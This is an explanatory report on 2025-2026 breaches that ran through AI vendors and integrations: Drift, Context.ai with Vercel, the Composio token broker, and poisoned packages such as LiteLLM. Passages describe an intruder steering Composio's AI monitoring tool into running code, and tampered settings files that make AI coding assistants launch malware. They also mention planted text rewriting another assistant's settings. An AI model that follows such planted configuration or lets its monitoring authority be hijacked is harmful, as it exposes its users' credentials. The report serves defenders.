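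The instruction to reconnect looks questionable in hindsight, because Salesloft didn't take Drift offline until 5 September and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends the same day. Customers who reconnected on 20 August may have given new tokens to a system that the intruder could still enter. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped when the tokens were revoked, so reconnecting may have done no harm.

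### The part AI played

News reports accurately described Drift as an AI chatbot or an AI agent, but the description can mislead. In the published accounts, the intruder took the tokens and sent ordinary database queries to Salesforce without using the chatbot, attacking its language model or planting text for it to obey. The attack would have worked equally well if a scheduling tool had held the same tokens. The Gainsight case was much the same, though the software was not a chatbot. Microsoft reports that in June 2026 an intruder used credentials from Klue, a market intelligence platform, in the same way.

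AI mattered mainly because it gave companies a reason to grant access. A sales chatbot is more useful when it can look up the person it is talking to, book a meeting and record the result, and each of these tasks may require another connection. The intruder stole tokens for services including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security.

An integration could also have more access than its job seemed to require. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors start a conversation, but the integration's credential could export the text of Cloudflare's support tickets. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs, and never to give a vendor an administrator's account.

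## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: a breach through a supplier the victim never hired

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, disclosed a breach that had come through an AI company called Context.ai. Unlike Drift's clients, who had chosen to use Drift, Vercel had never hired Context.ai. A Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to a work account. Someone who had broken into Context.ai stole the resulting token, got into Vercel's systems, and read settings that Vercel's customers had stored there, which could include passwords and keys.

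### From one computer to customers' keys

Context.ai sells AI agents to businesses. In June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, a self-service product for consumers. The suite's agents could prepare documents and presentations, and act in a user's other applications if the user connected them. Context.ai kept the tokens for these connections in its AWS environment.

| What the intruder reached | Who administered it | Trust the intruder relied on |
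|---|---|---|
| A Context.ai employee's computer, February (probable) | Context.ai | The employee trusted a download |
| Context.ai's AWS environment, March | Context.ai | Probably logins saved on that computer |
| Users' tokens | Context.ai | Users had left the tokens in Context.ai's care |
| A Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Vercel, on Google's service | Google accepted the token that the employee had authorised |
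| Vercel's internal systems | Vercel | They accepted the employee's account |
| Customers' stored settings | Vercel | Customers had left them in Vercel's care, and its systems could decrypt them |

The evidence that malware led to the breach is circumstantial. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), a password-stealing program called Lumma Stealer infected the employee's computer after searches for cheats for the game Roblox. It took logins for Google Workspace and several developer tools. Hudson Rock considers it highly probable that the breach began there, mainly because it has no other such infection on record for Context.ai. But Context.ai has not said how the intruder got into AWS, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) lists the link as unconfirmed. Hudson Rock, which sells warnings about stolen logins, also says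 that it had these logins more than a month earlier and that quick action on them would have prevented everything that followed.

The browser history on the infected computer included settings pages for a Context.ai project hosted at Vercel. Context.ai therefore seems to have been a Vercel customer, although Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. But both companies say the intruder reached Vercel through a Vercel employee's Google account.

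Only part of the intruder's route from there to customers' settings is public. Vercel (2026) says the intruder took over the Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment. A Google token doesn't by itself log anyone in to Vercel, so something else must have connected the two accounts. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests a shared login system, a password found in email or files, or another connected tool.

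### One employee's permission

In its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Context.ai said that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. These may have covered less than the whole account. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, quotes a different wording from Context.ai, in which the employee allowed all the permissions that the product requested. Context.ai has not published a list of those permissions. Even a single permission can be broad. As Agarwal points out, full access to Google Drive covers every file the user can see, including files that colleagues have shared, so one employee's consent can expose other people's work.

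An employer can take this decision away from its staff by having its Google Workspace administrators block every outside application they haven't approved. Agarwal, whose employer sells security software, argues that this setting would have stopped the employee from making the connection. Vercel's settings allowed it. Under the stricter setting, though, anyone who wants to try a new tool has to wait for an administrator, who might then approve the same broad permissions. Agarwal blames the defaults more than the employee, because it is easy to tick every box when trying to get a tool working.

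Companies usually check a supplier's security when they buy something from it. The research firm Forrester observes in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* that Context.ai had no contract with Vercel and was not in any inventory of Vercel's suppliers, so nothing prompted a check. Forrester recommends treating any outside application with access to company data as a third party, even if the company pays nothing for it.

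Google's administration pages list the applications that employees have connected, so Vercel could have found Context.ai there. A company that counts its suppliers from invoices will miss such connections and underestimate the chance that one of its suppliers suffers a breach. Reviewing every connected application is a lot of work, so Forrester suggests ranking them by the access they have and checking the riskiest most carefully.

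### Where each company puts the responsibility

CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* noted that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, which it described as a small third-party tool. It said the compromise of Context.ai's Google application might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel's bulletin does not mention the "Allow All" grant or the settings that permitted it.

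Context.ai emphasised that Vercel was not its customer, that the employee had granted the permissions, and that Vercel's own configuration appeared to have allowed this. It said it had "detected and stopped" the March intrusion into its systems, but did not explain why its investigation had missed the stolen tokens.

These accounts are compatible, since the attack needed both a theft at Context.ai and a token worth stealing. Context.ai was responsible for guarding the tokens. Vercel decided which applications its employees could connect and how much access one employee's account had to customers' settings. The second decision would have mattered even without Context.ai, because an intruder could have taken over the same account another way. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, later said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that there were signs that malware had been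 spread to find keys to Vercel accounts, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*.

### What Context.ai missed in March

When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the AWS environment and the consumer product. Only on 19 April did it learn that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens, from information Vercel provided and further investigation of its own. The victim had therefore alerted the supplier. No contract between the two companies obliged Context.ai to warn Vercel, and in March it may not have known that Vercel was involved.

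Closing the servers did not cancel the tokens, which Google had issued. To keep access, the intruder would have needed a refresh token and the application's secret, both of which could have been in the same environment. Context.ai's description of its March response doesn't mention revoking users' tokens. Revoking them all would have caused little disruption, because the product was closing anyway. It might still have come too late to protect Vercel, since Trend Micro dates the first use of the employee's token to March and neither Context.ai nor Vercel has given a date.

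There were possible warning signs before Vercel's disclosure:

- On 27 March, Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context.ai hack* (2026). The extension carried a separate permission to read users' Drive files. It is unclear whether Google acted because of the intrusion.
- On 10 April, a Vercel customer received a warning from OpenAI about a leaked API key. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single public report, and that it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach at the time.

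Vercel has not said when it first noticed the intruder. Context.ai could not see what happened in Vercel's Google accounts, and anyone at Vercel who looked at the logs would have seen an application that an employee had authorised.

### Why "sensitive" settings stayed secret

The intruder was after environment variables. Customers use these stored settings for harmless details such as a website's name, but also for database passwords and keys to AI services. Vercel let customers mark variables as "sensitive" and found no evidence that the intruder had read any marked this way.

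Rauch said that Vercel stored all customers' variables in encrypted form, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, so encryption alone doesn't explain the difference. (Trend Micro describes the ordinary ones as unencrypted, which appears to be a mistake, since it also reports Rauch's statement.) Encryption in storage protects against a thief who copies the disks, but it does little against an intruder inside a system that decrypts values on request. Vercel had such a system because customers could look up their ordinary variables after saving them. When Vercel introduced the sensitive kind, it said that its systems could decrypt them only while building a customer's site, according to *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, so nobody, including the customer, could read them back once they were saved.

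The sensitive setting was off by default, so a database password counted as "non-sensitive" unless the customer had marked it sensitive. Vercel's early statements that only non-sensitive variables were exposed may therefore have sounded more reassuring than they should have.

In April, Vercel made new variables sensitive by default. In July, it began removing sensitive values of 32 characters or more from customers' build logs (Healey, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*, 2026). In August, it replaced the sensitive setting with a choice between two types, Config and Secret (Vercel, *Config and Secret environment variables*). Members of the customer's team who have access can still read a Config value, but a Secret value can only be used or replaced. Variables already marked sensitive automatically became Secrets.

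In the August update, Vercel also retired a policy that let a customer's team require every variable on its live site to be marked sensitive. Vercel did so because the policy also hid harmless settings, according to *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. Protection now depends more on each developer choosing correctly, although a choice labelled "Secret" is harder to overlook than an optional switch.

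### The customers at the end of the chain

None of these changes protected values that the intruder had already read. Suppose the appliance firm runs its spare-parts shop on Vercel and stored the key to the shop's order database as an ordinary variable. An intruder with that key could read customers' orders at the database provider. The firm chose Vercel and the database provider, but it had probably never heard of Context.ai and had no say in what a Vercel employee connected to a work account.

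As with the AWS keys in Cloudflare's support tickets, Vercel could warn the firm but could not cancel the database key. Deleting the shop from Vercel wouldn't help, because the key would still open the database. The firm would have to get a new key, cancel the old one, and publish the shop again, because the version already online would keep using the old key. Other suppliers had to warn their customers too. The database company Upstash advised its customers on Vercel to replace their Upstash credentials (Kavlak, 2026, *Using Upstash on Vercel?*).

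Vercel at first told customers it had not contacted that they had no reason to believe their credentials were compromised, according to Techzine's *Vercel hit by attack via compromised AI tool*. Within days it found a few more accounts that the intruder had compromised. It also found some customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise, which it does not believe began on its own systems. The broader advice to replace every ordinary variable that held a secret was therefore safer than waiting for a notice.

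### The seller's claims and the closure

The day before Vercel disclosed the breach, someone on a criminal forum offered to sell what they said were Vercel's access keys, source code and database. The seller also claimed to have records of 580 employees and wanted $2 million, according to TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'*. Vercel has confirmed that the intruder read some customers' variables, but it has not confirmed that anyone stole its source code or the other data the seller listed.

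The seller claimed to belong to ShinyHunters, the extortion group also named in the Gainsight case. The group denied involvement. Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts who reported on the Drift thefts, wrote on LinkedIn that the seller was probably an imposter, but that the exposure was real whoever was responsible.

A theft of publishing keys could have done far more damage. Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, and many developers install its code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to check the packages it publishes there, and found no tampering.

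Rauch strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the intruder moved quickly and seemed to know Vercel's systems well. Vercel has published no evidence for this, and an attack by a skilled person using ordinary scripts might look much the same. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the intruder manipulated Context.ai's models or agents. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) argues that AI mattered because, when a product's agents may need to do many different things, the product asks for broad permissions and stores them centrally. Arcade sells a competing way to manage such permissions, but its description fits the known facts.

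On 16 October 2026, almost six months after the disclosure, Vercel announced that it had completed all its remediation work and closed the incident. Its bulletin still doesn't give the number of affected customers. Closing the incident doesn't cancel stolen keys, so any that customers never replaced may still work.

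## Composio, 2026: the company that held other companies' keys

On 21 May 2026, someone broke into Composio, an integration broker that many developers of AI agents use. The intruder took the keys to about 5,000 GitHub accounts and a few dozen accounts at other services. Unlike Salesloft and Context.ai, which had stored tokens for their own products, Composio stored them for other companies' products, so many of the people at risk had probably never heard of it. Over the following days, Composio tried to cancel keys that other companies had issued, but could not cancel all of them.

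### What customers handed over

Composio advertises connections between AI products and more than 1,000 applications. In 2025 it claimed more than 100,000 developers and 200 companies as users, according to Entrepreneur. Developers pay Composio to store and renew their users' tokens.

Each request involves two kinds of key, according to *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026), a post on Composio's blog. The agent identifies itself with a Composio API key, which covers one of the developer's projects. Composio then finds the user's stored credential for the outside service and attaches it to the request. That credential is either an OAuth token or an API key that the user copied from the service's settings and pasted in.

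If Composio fails, an agent built this way can still write text, but it can't open a mailbox. Customers had similar problems before the breach. Every OAuth token belongs to an application registered with the provider, and customers could use Composio's registration instead of making their own. Google restricted Composio's shared application in September 2025, and X suspended another of its shared applications in February 2026. Composio (2026) noted on its status page that customers with their own Google registration were unaffected.

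### From a monitoring tool to running code

Composio (2026) described the intrusion in a bulletin that it updated until 27 May. The intruder tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, and then moved through Composio's systems in four steps:

1. The intruder gained a foothold in an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported broken connectors.
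2. Through that tool, the intruder obtained elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. The intruder registered malicious tool definitions, which tell the software what a tool does and how to run it.
4. These definitions eventually let the intruder run any code in the sandbox, the enclosed environment where Composio runs its tools.

Both pieces of automation made sense because outside services change their interfaces, and a broker with 1,000 connectors would struggle to fix each one by hand. But a repair system needs authority to change how tools work, which monitoring alone doesn't require. If the monitoring tool can direct repairs, anyone who controls it has much of the repair system's power. A company could easily overlook this and give the monitoring tool weak protection because it seems only to read and report.

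One remedy is to let the monitoring tool report faults but require a person to approve any new tool definition. A connector that breaks at night may then stay broken until morning. The bulletin doesn't describe the checks Composio had in place or explain whether the intruder steered the AI tool with planted text or broke into it some other way.

The bulletin also omits the route from the sandbox to the stored tokens. O'Leary's September account suggests why the sandbox was a good place to look for them. Composio encrypts stored credentials, as Vercel did, but has to decrypt them when a tool runs.

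Composio thought advanced AI had probably helped the intruder, citing the speed of the attack and the intruder's knowledge of Composio's systems. Vercel's chief executive had reasoned similarly a month earlier, and neither company has published stronger evidence.

### Sign-in links in employees' mailboxes

Composio also found that the intruder had used certain employees' Gmail tokens to enter some of its secondary systems. These systems let staff sign in with a "magic link", a single-use link sent by email that logs in whoever opens it. A token that could read an employee's Gmail was therefore enough to log in, without a password, to systems that Google didn't run. Composio advised other companies to turn off magic links for their own secondary systems.

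The bulletin doesn't say where the theft of Gmail tokens fits in the sequence, or connect it to the sign-in link for the monitoring tool. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) puts the theft first and says a stolen Gmail token led to the sign-in link, which is plausible. Kapoor's employer, Material Security, sells protection for Google Workspace. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by the same company, calls the Vercel and Composio breaches the same attack run twice. If the intruder found the Gmail tokens only after entering Composio, the two attacks are less alike.

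### How many keys

Composio listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and 29 at other services. Of those 29, 19 were its own test accounts. One of the GitHub tokens was also Composio's, and it opened the company's production code. Composio put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million:

5,042 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 1.7 million

The 0.3% covers only the leaks that Composio had identified. The intruder probably also had access to a cache (a temporary store) of 5,241 API keys, which appear to have been customers' keys to Composio itself. Anyone with one of these keys could act through every connection in a project, so the cache may have exposed far more accounts than the list of leaked connections includes. Some projects were probably at greater risk, because customers had been able to turn off a setting that hid the stored tokens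 from anyone with a valid API key.

Kapoor's subtitle refers to more than 10,000 stolen credentials, which is the total of the GitHub tokens and the cached keys. But the bulletin said only that the cached keys were more likely than others to have been compromised.

### Cancelling keys at a hundred services

Composio could cancel its own API keys without anyone's help. It revoked the 5,241 cached keys at once and acknowledged that this might have taken some customers' products offline. On Saturday 23 May, it told all customers to replace their keys by 11 pm California time, which gave them at most 18 hours. It then deleted every key created before 11 pm on 22 May.

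The users' connections were harder to cancel, because the outside services had issued those credentials. Composio first revoked all users' GitHub tokens. By 24 May it had revoked what it could at about 100 services, but it ran into several obstacles:

- Some providers offer no way to revoke one or both kinds of token, as Composio's *Changelog* (2026) had warned nine days before the breach. According to Okta's *Revoke Token*, a help page for Okta's own Excel Online connector, access tokens for that service cannot be revoked at all.
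- Google refused to revoke some tokens that still worked. This happened if a company's administrator had approved the application for its staff, or if someone had deleted or disabled the application. Disabling a compromised application is a natural first reaction, but here it could leave its tokens alive and harder to cancel.
- Most services don't let a broker cancel an API key that a user pasted in. Composio managed it at six, including Vercel and Cloudflare. Elsewhere, users had to cancel their own keys.

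Composio said there were some connections it could not revoke, fewer than 5% of the total. That figure probably leaves out most pasted API keys, since the bulletin discusses those separately. Even so, 5% of 1.7 million connections would be 85,000.

Deleting a connection removes Composio's copy of the token but doesn't cancel the token, so the provider still accepts the stolen copy. Deletion can also prevent revocation, because Composio needs its copy to ask the provider to revoke the token. The changelog therefore told customers to revoke first and delete afterwards. Composio had launched a command for this on 12 May, shortly before customers needed it.

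By 25 May, Composio had also contacted more than 50 outside providers, including OpenAI, Notion and Shopify, and asked them to find and cancel exposed keys. This was a sensible step, since a provider can reach account holders whom Composio has no way to contact. But it came four days after the breach, and it depended on each provider acting on the message. (Standards for sending such warnings automatically do exist.)

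A single provider can act faster on its own platform. When Salesforce detected unusual activity involving the Klue app in June, it disabled the app's connection for all its customers (Salesforce, 2026). No single provider could disable all of Composio's connections, because each provider, including GitHub, could cut off Composio only on its own platform.

### What three customers knew

Composio's direct customers had to work out which of their own users were at risk, and what Composio told them changed over three days.

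| Customer | What it learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagent, a platform for AI agents | Late on 21 May: the breach affected a small number of its users' GitHub tokens. 23 May: other tokens might be exposed too | Warned those users on 22 May; disabled all Composio integrations on 23 May |
| Mintlify, which hosts software documentation | By 23 May: the intruder might have reached credentials for its Slack agent and workflows | Disabled those features, tried to revoke the credentials and emailed the customers concerned |
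| Hatz AI, which sells AI tools to businesses | 23 May: it was not affected. Late that day: every customer should replace its keys and reset its connections | Disabled the integrations and revoked keys where it could |

Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Hyperagent found unusual activity in its Composio account on 23 May and learned that the exposure might have begun at 06:00 UTC on 21 May. Composio's bulletin told customers to check their GitHub logs from 08:05 UTC, so anyone who followed only that advice could have missed the first two hours.

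Mintlify handled its GitHub and GitLab integrations in-house, so Composio never held those tokens. This protected Mintlify's customers from the largest group of leaks. Mintlify posted its first notice at 18:32 UTC on 23 May, according to IsDown's *[Security Incident] Composio Connected Accounts* (2026), almost two hours before Composio advised all customers to have their users revoke everything. Mintlify first said it was replacing all the affected credentials, but its later notices said only that it had "attempted" to revoke them.

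Hatz AI had the least time to act. Its *Composio Tool Deprecation* records that Composio's first message arrived two days after the breach became public and indicated that Hatz was unaffected. Composio later explained that a customer might receive a warning after an all-clear because Composio's own understanding changed during the investigation. That is reasonable, but a customer that has just been cleared has little reason to disconnect anything.

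Suppose an employee of the appliance firm had connected a Gmail account and a Telegram bot to Hyperagent. In its notice, Hyperagent would have told the employee to remove Composio, a name the employee might never have seen, from Google's list of connected applications. The employee would also have had to cancel the Telegram key through Telegram, because neither Hyperagent nor Composio could cancel it. Pressing "disconnect" in Hyperagent would have removed only Hyperagent's access to the credential.

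The notices could also contradict each other. At noon in California on 24 May, Hyperagent's page still listed Vercel among the services whose keys only the user could revoke. Composio had already revoked Vercel keys that morning, and added this to its bulletin less than an hour later. The mistake was harmless because it led users to check a key that no longer worked, but wrongly telling them that a key had been revoked could have left a stolen key active.

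### Revoking too much or too little

If Composio cancelled most of its active connections, it cancelled around 300 for every one it had confirmed as leaked. Each had to be set up again, often by a person logging in and approving the request. The clean-up also broke parts of Composio's own service, as its status log shows:

- On 22 May, customers received no automatic event notifications for about six hours, because Composio had changed its internal passwords and misconfigured one service.
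- On 24 May, Composio took its dashboard down for about 15 hours while it disguised its login code, in case the intruder had copied it.
- Composio's command-line tool was unusable for more than a day after Composio revoked all its logins.
- On 26 May, a firewall blocked valid requests for hours.

Composio also restricted existing API keys to the internet addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach. This would stop most thieves, but it locked out legitimate users who connected from a new address.

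Revoking too few keys causes less disruption at first, but the harm is harder to see. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports a case in which a master key that nobody had revoked led to further theft and a malicious software release. The outage caused by revoking keys ends when customers reconnect, but a thief may be able to use a working token for months, and the owner may never notice. When a broker can't tell which keys the intruder read, it is usually better to revoke all of them, even if some were never read.

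Composio's decision on 23 May to revoke tokens widely therefore seems right, and the main criticism is that it came late. For the first two days, Composio concentrated on GitHub tokens and the leaks it had confirmed. Tokens for other services may have stayed active throughout, although Composio hasn't reported that anyone misused them.

Better tools could make this choice less disruptive. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (August 2026) announced that administrators could revoke all of a user's credentials of one type and leave the others working. That helps if the administrator knows which type the thief took, but it doesn't separate stolen tokens from safe ones of the same type.

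### Where the keys went next

Some customers removed Composio as their broker. Mintlify ended its Composio integrations while it looked for a safer way to restore the features, and Hyperagent began building its own connections to common services. Hatz AI offered direct replacements for eight of its 14 affected integrations. It had no official replacement for the other six, which included Gmail and LinkedIn, and suggested that customers might connect through Zapier or Make. Those are also brokers, so customers who switched to them would still have a third party holding their keys.

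Going without a broker has risks too. A small developer may store tokens less carefully than a specialist, and would have to write its own code to revoke them at each service. Composio's central store made the breach larger, but it also let one company cancel tokens at about 100 services within days.

Other companies concentrate keys in the same way. In October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, was already shutting down. OpenCode's Console service stored teams' keys to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users.

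By September, according to O'Leary, Composio had switched to storing only hashes of its own API keys, which cannot be turned back into the keys, and no longer returned users' tokens to anyone who asked for them. But by default it keeps the full contents of requests and responses, which could include the text of emails, for up to a year. Customers can turn this off for new requests.

Customers can also hold the encryption keys for their users' credentials in their own cloud. O'Leary writes that revoking the master key then makes every credential "go dead" at once. Revoking it would make the encrypted copies unreadable, but a token that a thief had already copied in readable form would still work until the provider cancelled it.

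Deleting a connection still doesn't revoke its token by default. Composio's *Connected Accounts* describes an option to do both at once, but the customer has to turn it on. A customer who deletes a connection to be safe may therefore leave a working token behind. There is a case for this default, because revocation is irreversible and a customer who deletes a connection by mistake may want it back.

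## Poisoned software packages that spread through AI developers' tools, 2026

Intruders had to break into Salesloft, Context.ai and Composio to reach the keys each stored for other companies. During 2026, attackers also collected keys from many companies at once by tampering with free software that developers download and run. Some of the stolen keys belonged to people who publish such software, so attackers could use them to tamper with more software and steal more keys.

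### How one package reaches many companies

A package is a bundle of code for use in other programs. Developers publish packages in public registries such as npm and the Python Package Index (PyPI), and an installer program downloads them on request. Most packages rely on others, which the installer also downloads.

If the appliance firm's developers build their own small assistant with CrewAI, a toolkit for AI agents, the installer also adds LiteLLM because CrewAI depends on it, even though nobody at the firm chose it. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists nine AI toolkits that depend directly on LiteLLM and puts the package's downloads at 95 million a month.

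Unless developers pin a package to an exact version, a fresh installation usually takes the newest one. Many companies also have build systems that test and publish their code automatically, and these may reinstall every package several times a day. A tampered version can therefore reach thousands of machines within an hour. It runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, and build systems often hold keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and the package registry.

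### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build systems, close to their secrets. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, thinks this is why the criminal group TeamPCP targeted security tools.

On 28 February, according to the security company Snyk, an attacker exploited one of Trivy's GitHub workflows and stole a token that at least 33 of Aqua Security's workflows used. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but later found that it had missed some. According to Trivy's advisory, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, the replacement also took a few days and didn't cancel all the old credentials at once. The attacker could have used an old token to read the new ones.

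On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag is a label that a maintainer can move from one copy of the code to another, so workflows that used these tags to fetch old versions received malicious code. Projects that had pinned the component to a hash were safe, because a hash always identifies the same code. The remaining tag was safe because Aqua had published it with a GitHub feature that locks releases.

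LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively attributes the upload to credentials stolen in the Trivy attack, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that outside researchers reached the same conclusion.

| Date in 2026 | What the attacker used | What it opened |
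|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A badly configured Trivy workflow | A powerful token for Aqua's GitHub account |
| 19 March | Credentials that Aqua had not fully replaced | The build systems of Trivy's users |
| 24 March | LiteLLM's publishing credentials, probably stolen through Trivy | The machines of LiteLLM's users |

The attacker uploaded the LiteLLM files directly to PyPI, so the malicious code never appeared in the public repository, where a reviewer might have noticed it. The code collected environment variables, cloud keys and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

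The second version also added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the startup file and started another copy, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the finding, which exposed the attack.

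PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. If the appliance firm's build system had run during that time without pinning LiteLLM, it could have installed one of them through CrewAI. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it.

### Counting the victims and cancelling their keys

The number of organisations that lost keys is hard to determine. Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). But a company's domain could appear in such an archive without anyone having entered its systems. Australian police estimate that the whole TeamPCP campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations and that over 500,000 credentials were stolen, according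 to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026).

Removing a package from the registry doesn't cancel the keys it has already stolen. Palo Alto Networks' research team, cited by Business Standard, found that thieves pass stolen keys for AI services to resellers, who sell the computing time at a discount. The team also found that some victims had run up millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

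Google was able to warn some of the companies that had issued the stolen keys. According to 24 Канал's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by Ars Technica, a Google analyst spent months gaining a hacker's trust under a false identity and ended up in TeamPCP's private chat. Google's team found a server full of stolen credentials and sent hundreds of warnings to providers such as Amazon and Microsoft so that the providers could cancel the credentials. The warnings were useful, but defenders will rarely have this kind of access to a campaign.

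In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged membership of TeamPCP. The attacks on AI developers' packages continued after the arrests.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

A worm, malware that spreads by itself, can automate the chain from one project to the next. In September 2025, unknown attackers released one called Shai-Hulud, which compromised more than 180 npm packages. TeamPCP later copied it, according to Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido who sees no sign that the group wrote the original. The worm repeats a short cycle:

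1. A developer installs a tampered package, and the worm runs.
2. The worm searches the machine for credentials, including any that can publish packages.
3. It uses those credentials to publish tampered versions of the developer's own packages.
4. Other developers install these, and the cycle starts again.

A maintainer whose account publishes 20 packages can therefore infect all 20 sets of users by installing one bad update.

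On 11 May 2026, the copy, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared in more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official package of the AI company Mistral. SC Media reports that these packages have been downloaded over 518 million times, but far fewer people will have installed a tampered version. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material. In response, the company replaced certificates, which are files used to verify that software or servers belong to a company.

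LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using Mistral's package. Using fewer packages reduces exposure, but developers then have to write and maintain more code themselves.

A later wave, Miasma, put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's cloud-services packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. On 19 May, an attacker had used a contributor's credentials to tamper with Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI. The security company StepSecurity found that the June attack came through the same contributor's account, so Microsoft had probably not shut the attacker out completely in May, the same weakness as in Aqua's clean-up.

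GitHub disabled the repositories on Friday 5 June. *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* reports that visitors saw only a notice about a violation of GitHub's terms of service, and that Microsoft did not mention possible malicious content until the following Monday. Like Salesloft's first notice, this one gave people who had already downloaded the code little reason to suspect a theft.

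### Settings files that run commands

Hackers set up the malware in Microsoft's repositories to run when a developer opened the code in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The developer did not have to install a package.

A coding assistant reads settings files in the project it is working on. These files can describe the team's preferences and list commands to run, such as one that sets up a test database at the start of each session. StepSecurity found four settings files that all launched the same hidden program, a single line of scrambled code about 4.6 megabytes long. One of them, for the editor VS Code, worked without any AI and ran the program as soon as a developer opened the folder.

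Such files help malware persist because teams usually store them in the repository, so every new copy of the project includes them. Suppose a developer at the appliance firm finds a tampered package, deletes it and replaces every key on the machine. If the malware has already added a settings file to the project, it will run again the next time the developer opens the assistant, and it will find the new keys. The same will happen on the machine of a colleague who downloads the project, even if that colleague never installed the package.

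The assistant's ordinary behaviour also provides cover. It runs commands all day on the developer's machine, often with access to the developer's credentials, so one more command is easy to miss. An assistant can ask for approval before it runs a project's commands, but many people would readily approve them for a repository that belongs to Microsoft. (Planted text can also lead one assistant to rewrite another's settings, with no tampered package involved.)

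Developers should therefore review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code. After an infection, they need to search every branch and copy of a project for unfamiliar settings before issuing new keys.

### LiteLLM's signed malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its releases and moved them to a private repository. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish them. Even so, the project published malware again on 21 October, in version 1.107.0.

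The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises LiteLLM's own analysis. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. More than four months later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The platform only needed permission to propose code changes, but this token gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two more engineers.

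Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule to let any two engineers release a version together, so it could send customers fixes every day. The attacker met the two-person requirement alone, starting the release with one engineer's stolen token and approving it with another's.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built, signed and published the malware. Checking the signature would not have helped users, because a signature shows which system produced a file, not whether its code is safe. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, which leaves one less key to steal but would not have prevented the October attack.

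The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. The cloud security company Wiz put downloads in that time at about 49,000, although one company's build systems can account for many of them. The official Docker image, which had been safe in March, also contained the malware.

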